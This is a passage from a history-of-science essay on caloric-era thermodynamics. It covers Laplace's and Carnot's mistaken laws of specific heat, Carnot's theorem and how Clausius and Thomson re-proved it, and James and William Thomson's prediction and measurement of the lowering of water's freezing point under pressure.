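With γ = 1.40 the exponent is −0.286, so doubling the pressure should lower the specific heat of air by 18 per cent. This is false, but the best data of the time supported it. For the pressures that Delaroche and Bérard used, and with Gay-Lussac and Welter's γ of 1.3748, equal volumes should give out heat in the ratio 1.25, and the measured ratio was 1.24. This was a fair test of the caloric theory because γ came from a separate experiment, but the agreement was accidental.

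A more careful calculation in 1816 would have made the accidental agreement even closer. Laplace's rule holds exactly only for very small changes, and he applied it to a rise in pressure of 36 per cent. If γ is constant, the exact version gives γ = ln 1.3583 / ln 1.2396 = 1.4257. The speed of sound is then 337.2 m/s, almost exactly what the Academy had measured. This agreement is not meaningful, since the two runs taken separately give 356 and 322 m/s, but it would have looked like strong support to Laplace.

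The law also depends on the assumption that heat is proportional to volume at constant pressure. Henry Meikle, a British critic of Laplace, argued in 1826 that if γ is constant, specific heat must be independent of pressure and inversely proportional to absolute temperature. The caloric theory allows this relation, but Truesdell shows that Meikle was wrong to think it the only possibility. Under Meikle's law, the specific heat of air would fall by 27 per cent between 0 and 100 °C.

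### Carnot's law of specific heat

In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat* (1824), Carnot derived another law from the same premise. His theorem on heat engines had led him to the correct result that when a gas expands at a fixed temperature, the heat it absorbs depends only on the ratio of its final volume to its initial one. Expanding from one litre to two takes as much heat as expanding from two litres to four.

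Carnot then considered a gas that doubles in volume and also becomes one degree warmer. It could warm up first and then expand, or expand first and then warm up. If heat content is a state function, the total heat must be the same for both. Suppose that expanding takes a little more heat at the higher temperature. Then warming must take more heat, by the same amount, after the gas has expanded. The extra heat for expansion is the same for every doubling, so each doubling of the volume must raise the specific heat by the same amount:

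c_v = A + B log v,

where v is the volume and A and B are constants at a given temperature. De Oliveira (2025), in *Reflections of Sadi Carnot*, obtains the same logarithm with calculus.

Expansion does take more heat at a higher temperature, because the hotter gas is at a higher pressure and does more work as it expands. The extra heat equals the extra work, so warming the gas takes the same heat at either volume. Carnot mistook this difference in work for a difference in specific heat.

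Carnot also concluded, correctly, that c_p − c_v is the same at every density. This difference is the heat needed to expand the gas by a fixed fraction of its volume, and his result about expansion shows that density does not affect it. He noticed that Gay-Lussac and Welter had reported a constant ratio of the specific heats, where he expected a constant difference. Since the specific heats seemed to vary so little, he thought the ratio and the difference could both be nearly constant. Both are constant, because neither specific heat varies appreciably.

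Carnot took the size of the variation from Delaroche and Bérard. He quoted them as finding that the specific heat fell to 0.967 of its ordinary value under a metre of mercury. Fox's account gives a much larger fall, to 0.913. With Carnot's figure, each doubling of the pressure lowers the specific heat by 0.084 of its ordinary value. The table compares his law with Laplace's, taking the specific heat at one atmosphere as 1 and γ as 1.3748.

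| Pressure (atmospheres) | c_p on Laplace's law | c_p on Carnot's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The specific heat of air actually rises by a per cent or two at ten atmospheres. Carnot carried his table up to 1,024 times the ordinary density and noted that beyond this the specific heat would reach zero and then become negative. His value for c_v, 0.700 in ordinary air, would already be −0.056 after nine doublings of density, so air in a rigid box would get colder when heated. Carnot suspected that his figures fell too fast and blamed the narrow range of the experiments.

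### Why heat does more work at lower temperatures

Carnot used this supposed change in specific heat to work out whether a quantity of heat passing through an engine from a body at 100 °C to one slightly cooler produces as much work as the same quantity passing from a body at 1 °C to one slightly cooler.

He imagined running the same small engine cycle at each temperature, with the same mass of air expanding between the same two volumes. At any given volume, cooling air by one degree lowers its pressure by the same amount whether it starts hot or cold. The work gained in each cycle comes from the difference in pressure between expansion and compression, so it is the same at both temperatures. The remaining question is whether the air absorbs more heat when it expands at 100° or at 1°.

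To settle this, he again compared two ways of heating and expanding air. Air at 1° can warm to 100° in its small volume and then expand, or it can expand at 1° and then warm to 100° in its larger volume. He assumed that both ways take the same total heat. According to Delaroche and Bérard, thinner air has a slightly larger specific heat, so warming the air takes more heat if it expands first. The expansion must then take less heat at 1° than at 100°. Since the work is the same, a unit of heat produces more work at the lower temperature.

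Carnot's conclusion is true. The heat that air absorbs in expanding is proportional to its absolute temperature, so expansion at 100° takes 36 per cent more heat than at 1°. But his argument makes the same two false assumptions as Laplace's calculation of γ, that the total heat is the same for both routes and that the specific heat of air increases as it gets thinner. Correcting only the second leads to the false conclusion that heat produces equal work at all temperatures. Carnot saw this consequence and wrote that the difference "would be nothing" if air's capacity for heat did not change with density.

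He expected the difference to be very slight, though his own figures imply a fairly large one. He reckoned that expanding the air by 1.24 per cent takes as much heat as warming it by one degree at constant pressure. With that heat as the unit, doubling the volume at 1° would take about 56 units. His specific heats add 0.084 units for each of the 99 degrees between 1° and 100°, or about 8 units in all. This is an increase of 15 per cent, less than half the true increase.

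Truesdell calls the result a tribute to Carnot's insight, since physicists later rejected both the theory and the data behind it. Carnot's printed argument does not show a sound instinct about engines, though he may well have had one. He was more clearly right to be cautious about the data, writing that the variation Delaroche and Bérard reported was so small that it might be due to errors of observation or to some circumstance they had overlooked.

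### Regnault's measurements

The error lasted until the 1850s. *On the Air-Engine*, which quotes a letter that Thomson wrote in January 1851, still took its ratio of the specific heats from Delaroche and Bérard's experiments. The French experimenter Victor Regnault had the equipment to correct their results much sooner. In 1842 he had begun a government-funded programme to measure everything relevant to steam engines, but he started with thermometers and small departures from the gas laws, and did not publish his specific heats of gases until 1853.

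By then the new theory of energy had already yielded a value. A pound of air that warms by 1 °F at constant pressure does about 53 foot-pounds of work pushing back the atmosphere. At Joule's rate of 772 foot-pounds per unit of heat, that work takes 0.069 units, which must be the difference between c_p and c_v. If γ is 1.40, the difference is two-sevenths of c_p, so c_p is about 0.24 (taking the specific heat of water as 1), compared with Delaroche and Bérard's 0.267. William Rankine, a Scottish engineer, made a calculation of this kind in 1850.

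Regnault improved on their method by passing much larger quantities of gas through his calorimeter in a continuous stream. He got about 0.238 for air, close to Rankine's prediction, and found that the specific heats of several gases were very nearly constant. Clausius had assumed this in 1850 on theoretical grounds. Mendoza dates Regnault's final disproof of the pressure effect to 1862.

Truesdell argues that correct measurements in 1812 would have forced any competent theorist to reject the caloric theory, and that Carnot could have been the one to do it. This is plausible, but a correct experiment on compressed air would not have been enough. Even if specific heat did not vary with pressure, a caloric theorist could have kept a constant γ by adopting Meikle's law, under which specific heat varies with temperature, so someone would have had to rule out that law too. Laplace would have found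 it harder than most to adopt, since he already assumed that at constant pressure each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat.

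## Carnot's theorem on the efficiency of heat engines

Carnot's faulty law of specific heat was a by-product of his inquiry into how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat. His main conclusion, now called Carnot's theorem, is correct, but his proof is invalid because it relies on the same false premise as the law of specific heat.

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, was 28 when he published the *Reflections* in 1824. Steam engines already drained mines, drove ships and spun cloth, but Carnot thought engineers were still improving them "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether the improvements had a limit, and whether air, or the vapour of alcohol or mercury, would yield more motive power than steam from the same heat. *Motive power* was his term for work, which he measured as a weight multiplied by the height an engine could raise it.

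This was an unusually general question. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, contrasts it with Thomas Tredgold's *The Steam Engine* (1827), a standard manual that dealt with furnaces, boilers and steam passages separately. Tredgold also tabulated the properties of several liquids and recommended water. Norton traces Carnot's ambition to his father, Lazare Carnot, who published a general theory of machines such as levers, pulleys and waterwheels in 1783. Lazare found that a machine loses motion whenever its parts strike each other, so the most efficient machine runs without jolts.

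On Norton's reading, Sadi Carnot identified heat passing directly from a hot body to a much colder one as the heat engine's equivalent of a jolt. This heat does no work, though it could have driven an engine. In the best possible engine, therefore, bodies of noticeably different temperatures never touch, and the working substance changes temperature only by expanding or contracting.

Such an engine is *reversible*. The temperatures and pressures in it are so nearly balanced that a slight change makes every stage run the other way. The engine then uses up the work it produced and returns the heat it moved. Norton objects that the idea, taken literally, contradicts itself, since no heat flows between bodies at exactly the same temperature. Carnot had noticed this difficulty and argued that the temperature difference could be as small as one liked, comparing it to the small quantities that mathematicians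 neglect in calculus. A real engine can approach reversibility but never reach it.

### The four-stage cycle

Carnot's ideal engine consists of a cylinder of air with a piston and two bodies, one hot and one cold, each large enough to stay at a constant temperature. Suppose the hot body is at 400 K (127 °C) and the cold one at 300 K (27 °C). Kelvins count upwards from absolute zero. The figures below are modern and use one unit for both heat and work.

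1. The air touches the hot body and expands from 1 litre to 3 litres, staying at 400 K. It takes in 100 units of heat and does 100 units of work on the piston.
2. Away from both bodies, the air expands further, to 6.2 litres. No heat enters, so it cools to 300 K as it does another 57 units of work.
3. The air touches the cold body, and the piston squeezes it to 2.05 litres at 300 K. This takes 75 units of work, and the air gives out 75 units of heat.
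4. Away from both bodies, the piston squeezes the air back to 1 litre. This takes 57 units of work and warms the air to 400 K.

The air is now back in its original state. It has done 157 units of work and taken back 132, for a gain of 25. Carnot explained the gain without figures, and his explanation is correct in either theory of heat. At any given position of the piston, the air is hotter while it expands than while it contracts, so it pushes harder on the way out than the piston has to push on the way back.

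The theories differ over stage 3. In modern physics, the 25 units of work come from 25 units of heat that never reach the cold body. Carnot believed that the air gave out all 100 units in that stage and that the work came from heat passing from a hot place to a cold one.

Carnot's instructions for the cycle do not depend on this belief. He began his description partway through the first expansion, at 2.05 litres in this example, and ended the compression against the cold body when the piston returned to that point. He then had the air compressed, with no heat escaping, until it reached the temperature of the hot body. Because these instructions use only volumes and temperatures, the cycle closes whatever heat is. If he had said to compress the air until it had given back all the heat it took in, the cycle would not have closed.

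When run backwards, the same engine takes 75 units of heat from the cold body, uses 25 units of work and delivers 100 units of heat to the hot body. A domestic refrigerator does the same kind of thing, but less efficiently.

### What the theorem states

Carnot's theorem is that no engine working between two given temperatures can get more work from a given amount of heat than a reversible engine working between the same two temperatures.

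All reversible engines working between those temperatures are therefore equally efficient. If one were more efficient than another, it would beat a reversible engine, which the theorem rules out. So the limit is the same whether the engine contains steam, air or mercury vapour. In Carnot's words, the quantity of motive power "is fixed solely by the temperatures" of the two bodies. The "given amount of heat" must mean the heat the engine takes from the hot body. Carnot did not need to specify this because he thought the same amount came out at the cold end.

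Carnot used the theorem to deduce properties of gases that nobody had measured. If a litre of hydrogen and a litre of carbon dioxide start at the same temperature and pressure and go through the same very small cycle, they do the same work, because they obey the same gas law and so exert the same pressure throughout. By the theorem, they must also take in the same heat. Doubling the volume of a litre of gas at constant temperature therefore takes the same heat for every gas. Carnot also concluded that the difference between the two specific heats is the same for equal volumes of all gases.

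Both results are true of gases that obey the gas law. In *On the Moving Force of Heat* (1850), Clausius derived them again without assuming that heat is conserved, and noted that Dulong's experiments had very nearly confirmed the one about specific heats. *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work and a mathematical theory* remarks that anyone who looked only at Carnot's strongest results might conclude even now that the caloric theory was right.

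### The proof with two engines

Carnot proved the theorem twice. His first proof used a steam cycle, and he pointed out its weakness himself. The water ended the cycle at the temperature of the cold body, so something hotter had to reheat it, and a reversible engine must avoid such contact between bodies at different temperatures. His second proof used an air cycle, which avoids this problem. In both proofs, he supposed that a more efficient engine existed and showed that this would lead to an absurdity.

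Suppose a reversible engine takes 100 units of heat from a body at 400 K and yields 25 units of work, and a better engine yields 30 units of work from the same heat. If the better engine runs forwards, 25 of its 30 units of work can drive the reversible engine backwards. The reversible engine then returns to the hot body the 100 units of heat that the better engine took, and 5 units of work are left over.

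In Carnot's accounting, the better engine has carried 100 units of heat from the hot body to the cold one, and the reversible engine has carried 100 units back. Both bodies and the air in both engines have returned to their original states. The five units of work have therefore come from nothing, and the pair of engines could go on producing work forever. Carnot called this "an unlimited creation of motive power" and declared it inadmissible, so the better engine cannot exist.

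Carnot relies on conservation of heat to conclude that the cold body ends up unchanged. The arrangement of the engines ensures only that the hot body gets back the heat it lost. For the cold body, Carnot also had to assume that each engine gives out as much heat as it takes in. This follows from claims 3 and 4 of the caloric theory, that heat is conserved and that heat content is a state function.

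Carnot stated the assumption in a footnote, writing that it had "never been called in question" and that calorimeter experiments had verified it in many cases. But those experiments mostly compared bodies warming and cooling without doing appreciable work, so they could not have exposed the error.

The table gives the correct accounting. A plus sign means that a body gains heat or that an engine produces work.

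| | Hot body | Cold body | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better engine, forwards | −100 | +70 | +30 |
| Reversible engine, backwards | +100 | −75 | −25 |
| Total | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Total on Carnot's accounting | 0 | 0 | +5 |

The better engine turns 30 units of heat into work and so passes only 70 to the cold body. The reversible engine draws 75 units from the cold body, which therefore loses 5 units overall. Those 5 units supply the 5 units of work, so energy is conserved and Carnot's contradiction disappears. A machine that runs by cooling the colder of two bodies would be very strange, but the first law of thermodynamics does not forbid it.

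Thomson correctly wrote in 1851 that Carnot's demonstration "utterly fails" for this reason. Erlichson (1999), in *Sadi Carnot, 'Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics'*, maintains that the proof works in either theory of heat, because the combined engines would produce work while transferring no net heat. But the net transfer is zero only if the two engines are equally efficient. If one is more efficient, as the proof supposes, it gives less heat to the cold body than the other takes away.

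### The waterfall

Carnot compared his engine to a waterfall. The work a waterfall can do depends on the quantity of water and the height it falls. Similarly, the work heat can do depends on the quantity of caloric and the difference in temperature, which he called "the height of its fall". In each case, no machine can exceed a certain amount of work, whatever its design.

Carnot was careful not to take the comparison with a waterfall too far. The work of a waterfall is exactly proportional to its height, but he did not know whether the work of heat was proportional to the difference in temperature. Later in the book, he concluded, on bad evidence, that a given fall in temperature produces more work at lower temperatures.

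Norton carries out the two-engine proof with waterwheels. An ideal waterwheel can drive an identical one backwards, so that the second lifts all the water that the first lets down. If some other wheel could get more work from the same water, it could replace the first wheel, lift all the water back up, and have work left over. The argument is sound for water because all the water that leaves the upper pond arrives in the lower one. Restoring the upper pond therefore restores the lower one too, and the extra work would have no source. Carnot in effect applied this valid proof to heat, which is not conserved.

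The comparison also raised a question that troubled Thomson in the 1840s. If work comes from the fall of heat, what happens to the work that heat could have done when it instead leaks along a metal bar from a hot body to a cold one? Clausius reports that Thomson considered this a main objection to Carnot's theory, because it was hard to conceive of an absolute loss of mechanical force in nature.

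### How Clausius and Thomson restored the theorem

Carnot's book attracted little attention for two decades. Neither Clausius nor Thomson could find a copy at first, according to de Oliveira, and both learned the theory from an 1834 paper in which the French engineer Émile Clapeyron put it into equations. By 1849 Thomson had read the book. He knew that Joule's experiments conflicted with the theory, but thought that giving up conservation of heat would lead to "innumerable other difficulties" and require an entirely new theory.

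Clausius thought the difficulties of reconciling Carnot's principle with Joule's results were smaller than they seemed. He separated the principle into two statements: an engine produces work only when heat passes from a hot body to a cold one, and no heat is lost on the way. Joule's results contradicted only the second. An engine might use up part of the heat and pass on the rest, with both parts in a fixed relation to the work. Clausius could therefore keep the theorem if he found another proof.

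Clausius kept Carnot's two engines but matched them so that no work was left over. In the example, the supposed better engine needs only 83.3 units of heat to produce 25 units of work, and it gives 58.3 units to the cold body. That work drives the reversible engine backwards, so that it takes 75 units from the cold body and delivers 100 to the hot one. The cold body has then lost 16.7 units of heat, the hot body has gained them, and nothing else has changed. He rejected this outcome because heat "everywhere exhibits the tendency to annul differences of temperature", which is the basis of his version of the second law.

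Thomson found his own proof early in 1851, before he knew that Clausius had one. He matched the engines as Carnot had, so that the hot body gets back all its heat and five units of work remain. That work must come from heat drawn out of the cold body, which Thomson ruled out with an axiom, his own version of the second law. He credited Clausius with priority and called the reasoning in both proofs "strictly analogous" to Carnot's.

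Clausius and Thomson based the second law on how heat behaves in all known cases, not on mechanics or the conservation of energy. Their proofs kept Carnot's method of using one engine to run a reversible engine backward. Carnot had argued that an engine more efficient than the reversible one would create work from nothing, but they argued that it would violate the second law.

Thomson had taken a reasonable risk by using the theorem before he had the new proof. He noted that Carnot's conclusion could still be true even though its demonstration had failed. He thought it so probable that in 1850 he combined it with Joule's principle, which had just invalidated its proof, to calculate the work of steam engines and air engines.

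### The formula for the limit

Textbooks now give the limit as a formula. A reversible engine that takes heat from a body at absolute temperature T₁ and gives heat to one at T₂ converts into work the fraction

efficiency = 1 − T₂/T₁.

Between 400 K and 300 K this is one quarter, which gives the figure of 25 units. Carnot did not have the formula. Erlichson points out that it requires the conservation of energy and the absolute temperature scale, both of which came after Carnot's death in 1832.

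De Oliveira derives the fraction of heat that a reversible engine passes on by putting engines in a chain. Suppose one reversible engine works between 400 K and 350 K, and a second takes the heat that the first gives out and works between 350 K and 300 K. Together they make a reversible engine between 400 K and 300 K. If the first passes on 7/8 of its heat and the second passes on 6/7 of what it receives, the pair passes on 7/8 × 6/7 = 3/4. By Carnot's theorem, the fraction passed on depends only on the two temperatures, and the fractions for successive engines must always multiply in this way. That is possible only if each fraction is a ratio φ(T₂)/φ(T₁), where T₁ is the hotter temperature, T₂ is the colder one, and φ depends only on temperature. Physicists define absolute temperature as φ, so the fraction is T₂/T₁.

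In the caloric theory, every engine in the chain passes on all the heat it receives, so the total work is the sum of the work done at each step. Calculating it requires only the work that a unit of heat yields per degree when the temperature difference is very small. By Carnot's theorem, this quantity depends only on the temperature, and physicists came to call it *Carnot's function*, μ. Carnot could not say how it varied, but in 1850 Clausius combined the theorem with Joule's principle to show that it is inversely proportional to the absolute temperature.

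Even with this correct value of μ, the caloric theory gives the wrong limit for a large difference in temperature. Adding up the steps from 300 K to 400 K gives 100 × ln(4/3), or 28.8 units of work from 100 units of heat, whereas the true limit is 25. The result is too high because the sum counts all 100 units of heat at every step, including the part that earlier engines have already turned into work. For a difference of one degree near room temperature, the error is less than a fifth of one per cent. The caloric theory was therefore right that a limit exists and depends only on the temperatures, and its value for the limit is accurate when the temperature difference is small.

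Erlichson gives Carnot too much credit in suggesting that he foresaw the modern formula. Erlichson's evidence is that Carnot said the work depends on the heat and the difference in temperature, and is greater at lower temperatures. The modern formula does have these properties. For example, a fall of 50 degrees yields 12.5 units of work per 100 units of heat starting from 400 K, and 14.3 starting from 350 K. But countless other formulas have the same properties, and Carnot did not choose among them.

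### Carnot's doubts about caloric

Carnot had doubts about the caloric theory, even though his proof relied on it. In one footnote he stated that nobody had questioned the conservation of heat, but also that the foundations of the theory "require the most careful examination" and that many experimental facts seemed almost inexplicable. In another footnote, defending the impossibility of perpetual motion, he asked whether heat and electricity could be anything other than some kind of motion.

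In notes he never published, Carnot gave up the caloric theory. He wrote that one should abandon a hypothesis when it no longer explains the phenomena, and that the hypothesis of caloric as a subtle fluid no longer did. He cited Rumford's friction experiments and added an argument about air pumps. If a pump draws air from a vessel while fresh air enters, the vessel's temperature stays the same, but the pump compresses the air and drives it out hot. The air might enter at 10 degrees and leave at 100, so the motion of the pump must have created heat.

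He also argued from radiant heat, which accompanies light and travels at the same speed. Physicists had come to regard light as a vibration, and he thought it ridiculous to treat the heat that came with it as a stream of matter. Radiant heat warms the bodies it strikes, so if caloric were matter, a motion would have to produce matter, which he thought impossible.

Carnot concluded that heat is motive power that has changed its form, and that the total quantity of motive power in nature never changes. He estimated that raising a cubic metre of water by one metre uses up 2.70 units of heat, by which he meant kilocalories. Erlichson converts this to 3.63 joules per calorie, about 13 per cent below the modern value of 4.19. Carnot planned to measure the conversion rate more accurately by drilling metal under water, hammering lead and churning water in a small cask. Joule later did the water-churning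 experiment with his paddle-wheel.

A calculation in Carnot's notes helps explain why nobody had noticed that engines use up heat. He considered an engine that raised 20 cubic metres of water by one metre for each kilogram of coal. He estimated that the engine would turn 54 units of heat into work, less than one hundredth of the 7,000 units produced by burning the coal. Measuring the heat that reached the condenser would hardly have revealed this loss, since far more heat escaped through the chimney and the boiler walls. Carnot asked himself whether it was "absolutely certain" that steam which had driven an engine could still warm the condensing water as much as steam sent there directly.

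Carnot died of cholera at 36, and his brother Hippolyte did not make the notes public until 1878, too late to influence anyone. Erlichson, like Hippolyte, dates the notes after the *Reflections*, while Norton says they were apparently written earlier. If Norton is right, Carnot published a proof that depended on a premise he had already privately rejected.

### Was conserved caloric a fortunate error?

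Later physicists tended to treat the use of caloric in Carnot's book as a flaw. Norton quotes James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1871 proposed to keep Carnot's important step and avoid his error. But Norton argues that the error was "fortuitous", because it helped Carnot in two ways.

Carnot believed, following the caloric theory, that an engine could not destroy heat, so the heat had to go somewhere. He therefore described every engine as working between a hot body and a cold one, and their temperatures were the obvious things for the limit on its efficiency to depend on. Someone who starts instead from the modern idea that engines turn heat into work will naturally suppose that the best engine turns all of it into work, and that the heat going to the condenser is waste that a better design might eliminate.

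Treating heat as conserved also meant that Carnot did not have to propose a new law of nature. If heat is conserved, an engine more efficient than a reversible one would create work from nothing, which physicists already agreed was impossible. Norton adds that the proof does not require full conservation of energy, since it would hold even if work could be destroyed, as in Lazare Carnot's theory of collisions, provided that work could not be created. Without conservation of heat, only the second law of thermodynamics can rule out such an engine, and nobody had stated that law in 1824.

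Comparing the proofs makes the point about the new law hard to dispute, but the point about the cold body is less certain, because Carnot had a practical reason for including one. An engine works by making a substance expand, and it has to make the same substance contract before it can start again. Carnot wrote that this takes alternate heating and cooling, and that cooling a substance requires something colder. Even an engine that blows its steam into the open air uses the atmosphere as a condenser. None of this depends on caloric, but it shows only that an engine must give *some* heat to a cold body. A designer might still hope to reduce the amount almost to nothing.

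Carnot's notes are better evidence for Norton's view. When he tried out the idea that heat is motion, he found that it fitted most of the known facts about heat, with one exception. He wrote that it would be difficult to explain why "a cold body is necessary" for producing motive power, and why one could not get motion simply by using up the heat of a warm body. He then asked whether an engine could use all of its heat, so that none reached the cold body. He saw that such an engine would let people produce motive power without burning fuel, "by mere destruction of the heat of bodies". Thomson's axiom rules out this machine, but Carnot had no such axiom and left the question unanswered. When he gave up the false premise of caloric, he also lost his only proof of the theorem.

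## The effect of pressure on the freezing point of water

Carnot's notes rejecting caloric were still unknown in the 1840s, so the brothers James and William Thomson worked from his published theory, in which an engine gives out all the heat it takes in. They used it to predict that each additional atmosphere of pressure would lower the freezing point of water by 0.0075 °C, an effect nobody had observed. William measured the effect a year later and found it about as large as predicted. The theory's assumption that heat is conserved is false, but in this problem it is off by only about one part in 36,000.

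### Freezing water without doing work

James Thomson was an engineer, and his brother William, two years younger, was professor of natural philosophy at Glasgow and later became Lord Kelvin. Smith, in *William Thomson and the Creation of Thermodynamics* (1977), traces the prediction to a talk William gave in April 1847 on an engine invented by the Scottish minister Robert Stirling. The engine repeatedly heats and cools the same air, and by Carnot's theory it does work only because one end is hotter than the other. William considered what would happen with both ends at the freezing point of water. Turning the engine would then take no work, apart from overcoming friction, but would still carry heat from one end to the other. If one end stood in a basin of water at 0 °C, and a stream at 0 °C ran over the other, the basin would gradually turn to ice without anyone doing any work.

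James Thomson recalled in *Theoretical Considerations on the Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing Point* (1849) that freezing water without doing work had at first seemed impossible to him. Water expands by about 9 per cent when it freezes, and the expansion can push a piston. If this were possible, one could freeze some water, use its expansion to lift a weight, melt the ice in a lake at the same temperature, and repeat the process forever. In a conversation with Stirling in 1848, James had distinguished a perpetual motion, such as a frictionless wheel that never stops, from a perpetual source of power. The freezing water would be a perpetual source of power, which he assumed could not exist.

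James could find no mistake in William's reasoning. He concluded that water under pressure must freeze at a lower temperature, because this would remove the free work.

His proof uses a cylinder of air in place of Stirling's engine. Someone pushes the piston in while the cylinder touches a lake at 0 °C, and the air gives heat to the lake. The cylinder then touches a small amount of water at 0 °C, and the piston moves back out. The expanding air draws heat from the water and freezes it. If the air stayed at 0 °C throughout, its expansion would return all the work done in compressing it. But the freezing water also expands, and can do extra work by pushing a second piston. To cancel this gain, the air must return less work than it received, so it must be colder while expanding than while being compressed. Because the air touches the freezing water as it expands, water that freezes under pressure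 must be colder than 0 °C.

This argument has the same gap as Carnot's proof of his theorem, since the extra work could come from the heat of the lake. The second law closes the gap in both by ruling this out.

### The ice engine

James found a way to calculate this small effect instead of trying to measure it. He imagined a Carnot engine that contained ice and water instead of air, with a piston one square foot in area. His unit of heat was the amount that warms a pound of water by 1 °C.

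1. The cylinder, full of ice at atmospheric pressure, stands on a lake at 0 °C. As the piston moves down, ice melts and draws heat from the lake. Making a cubic foot of water takes 4925 units of heat. The piston sinks by 0.087 feet, because the water takes up less room than the ice did.
2. On an insulating stand, the piston presses down slightly further and raises the pressure by p pounds per square foot. The mixture cools to its new freezing point, t degrees below zero.
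3. On a second lake at this lower temperature, the water freezes and pushes the piston up against the higher pressure, until the cylinder has given out 4925 units of heat.
4. On the insulating stand again, the piston returns to its first position, and the pressure and temperature return to their first values.

The piston goes down under ordinary pressure and comes up under a pressure greater by p, so the engine gains 0.087 × p foot-pounds of work.

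Carnot's theorem gives the same work in another way. Near the freezing point, Carnot's function μ, the work per unit of heat per degree, is 4.97 foot-pounds. So 4925 units of heat falling through t degrees must yield 4925 × 4.97 × t foot-pounds. Setting the two results equal gives

4925 × 4.97 × t = 0.087p, and therefore t = 0.00000355p.

One atmosphere is 2120 pounds per square foot, which gives t = 0.0075 °C.

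William had calculated μ from Regnault's measurements of steam for *An Account of Carnot's Theory of the Motive Power of Heat* (1849), a paper read to the Royal Society of Edinburgh on the same day as his brother's. In a steam engine working between 1 °C and 0 °C, one unit of heat produces about 5.2 cubic feet of steam, because steam is so thin at these temperatures. The pressure of steam is about 0.95 pounds per square foot higher at 1 °C than at 0 °C. The piston therefore goes out under a slightly higher pressure than it comes back, and for each unit of heat the engine does a net 5.2 × 0.95, or about 5, foot-pounds of work. Carnot's theorem allowed James to apply this value of μ to ice.

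James added a footnote at stage 3, where the cylinder has to give out all the heat it took in. He admitted that this step raised unanswered questions about whether work could turn into heat or heat into work. He wrote that he was relying on "the almost universally adopted supposition of the perfect conservation of heat".

Two of his other numbers were slightly off. Water expands by 9.1 per cent on freezing, not the 8.7 per cent he used, and the correct value of μ is about 5.13. These errors almost cancel, so the modern result is also 0.0075 °C per atmosphere.

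### William Thomson's measurement

Ten atmospheres of pressure should lower the freezing point of water by little more than a tenth of a degree Fahrenheit. In *The effect of pressure in lowering the freezing-point of water experimentally demonstrated* (1850), William explained why a mercury thermometer was unsuitable for measuring such a small change. Mercury moves unevenly in a very fine tube, and its weight distorts the glass of a large bulb. Ether expands eight or nine times as much as mercury for the same rise in temperature and is about a twentieth as dense. Robert Mansell of Glasgow made him an ether thermometer with about 71 scale divisions to the degree Fahrenheit. It was sealed inside a glass tube because pressure on the bulb would have squeezed the ether upwards.

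William lowered the thermometer into a strong glass cylinder of ice and water, with a lead ring to keep ice away from the scale. A screw forced a piston into the cylinder, and he measured the pressure by how much air trapped in a narrow tube shrank. He first succeeded on 10 January 1850 and described the result that day in a letter to the physicist Michael Faraday, *William Thomson to Faraday*. The ether in the thermometer stood still until he applied pressure, then fell rapidly, and it shot back up when he released the pressure. At about 19 atmospheres the temperature had fallen by 0.25 °F, and James's formula gave 0.256 °F.

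He then repeated the measurement more carefully. At 8.1 atmospheres he observed a drop of 0.106 °F, compared with a predicted 0.109. At 16.8 atmospheres he observed 0.232, compared with 0.227.

William had expected large discrepancies and was surprised by how closely his results agreed with the theory. His gauge and the calibration of his thermometer were so rough that he "could not but attribute" the agreement "in some degree to chance". In a second letter to Faraday, he estimated that his figure of 0.25 °F could be wrong by up to a tenth. The first letter also includes a reading at about 9 atmospheres that he did not compare with the theory. The ether fell 7½ divisions, or 0.107 °F, whereas the formula gives 0.12 °F. The experiments left no doubt that pressure lowers the freezing point, but they confirmed the size of the effect only to within about 10 per cent.

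By the same reasoning, the brothers expected pressure to raise the freezing point of most liquids, which contract when they freeze. Faraday had guessed this too. William also expected sudden compression to cool water slightly below 39 °F, where water shrinks as it warms, whereas it would warm most liquids. Thirty years later, the lowering of water's freezing point by pressure was so well established that Dewar, in *On the Lowering of the Freezing-Point of Water by Pressure* (1880), used it to check the accuracy of a pressure gauge.

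### Clapeyron's equation

James's calculation is a case of a general equation that Clapeyron had derived for liquids and their vapours in 1834. When a unit mass of a substance melts or boils at temperature T, it takes in latent heat L and its volume changes by Δv. If the temperature changes by a small amount dT, the pressure at which melting or boiling occurs changes by dp.

A small reversible engine working across this temperature difference gains Δv × dp of work, because its piston moves one way at one pressure and back at the other. By Carnot's theorem, the work is also μ × L × dT. Therefore

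dp/dT = μL/Δv.

This is Clapeyron's equation as a caloric theorist would write it. Steam takes up more room than water, so Δv is positive for boiling, and higher pressure raises the boiling point, as in a pressure cooker. Δv is negative for melting ice, so higher pressure lowers the melting point.

Clapeyron could not derive μ from theory. According to de Oliveira, Clapeyron hoped experiments would determine it, perhaps by measuring the speed of sound in gases at different temperatures. He calculated values at the boiling points of several liquids, and Carnot had calculated one for air. If Carnot's theorem is true, each should match the value for steam at the same temperature. William Thomson made this comparison in 1849. The table adds the modern value, and all values are in foot-pounds.

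| Substance | Temperature (°C) | μ from that substance | μ from Regnault's steam data | Modern μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.5 | 4.377 | 4.960 | 5.12 |
| Ether | 35.5 | 4.478 | 4.510 | 4.54 |
| Alcohol | 78.8 | 3.963 | 4.030 | 3.98 |
| Water (older data) | 100 | 3.658 | 3.837 | 3.75 |
| Turpentine | 156.8 | 3.530 | 3.449 | 3.26 |

The values for the four liquids are within 5 per cent of those for steam, which is good evidence for the theorem. Air is the outlier because Carnot used Delaroche and Bérard's faulty specific heats.

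The modern form of the equation requires a formula for μ, which one can find by running a very small Carnot cycle with air. Let J be the mechanical equivalent of heat, the amount of work equivalent to one unit of heat. Air at pressure p and absolute temperature T expands by dv and does p dv of work. Joule's stopcock experiment had shown that air keeps practically the same internal energy when it expands without a change of temperature. The heat it takes in must therefore supply all the work, so that heat is p dv/J. The air then contracts at a temperature lower by dT. Its pressure is now lower by the fraction dT/T, so the cycle gains p dv × dT/T of work overall. Dividing this by the heat taken in and by dT gives

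μ = J/T.

With this value, Clapeyron's equation becomes

dp/dT = JL/(TΔv).

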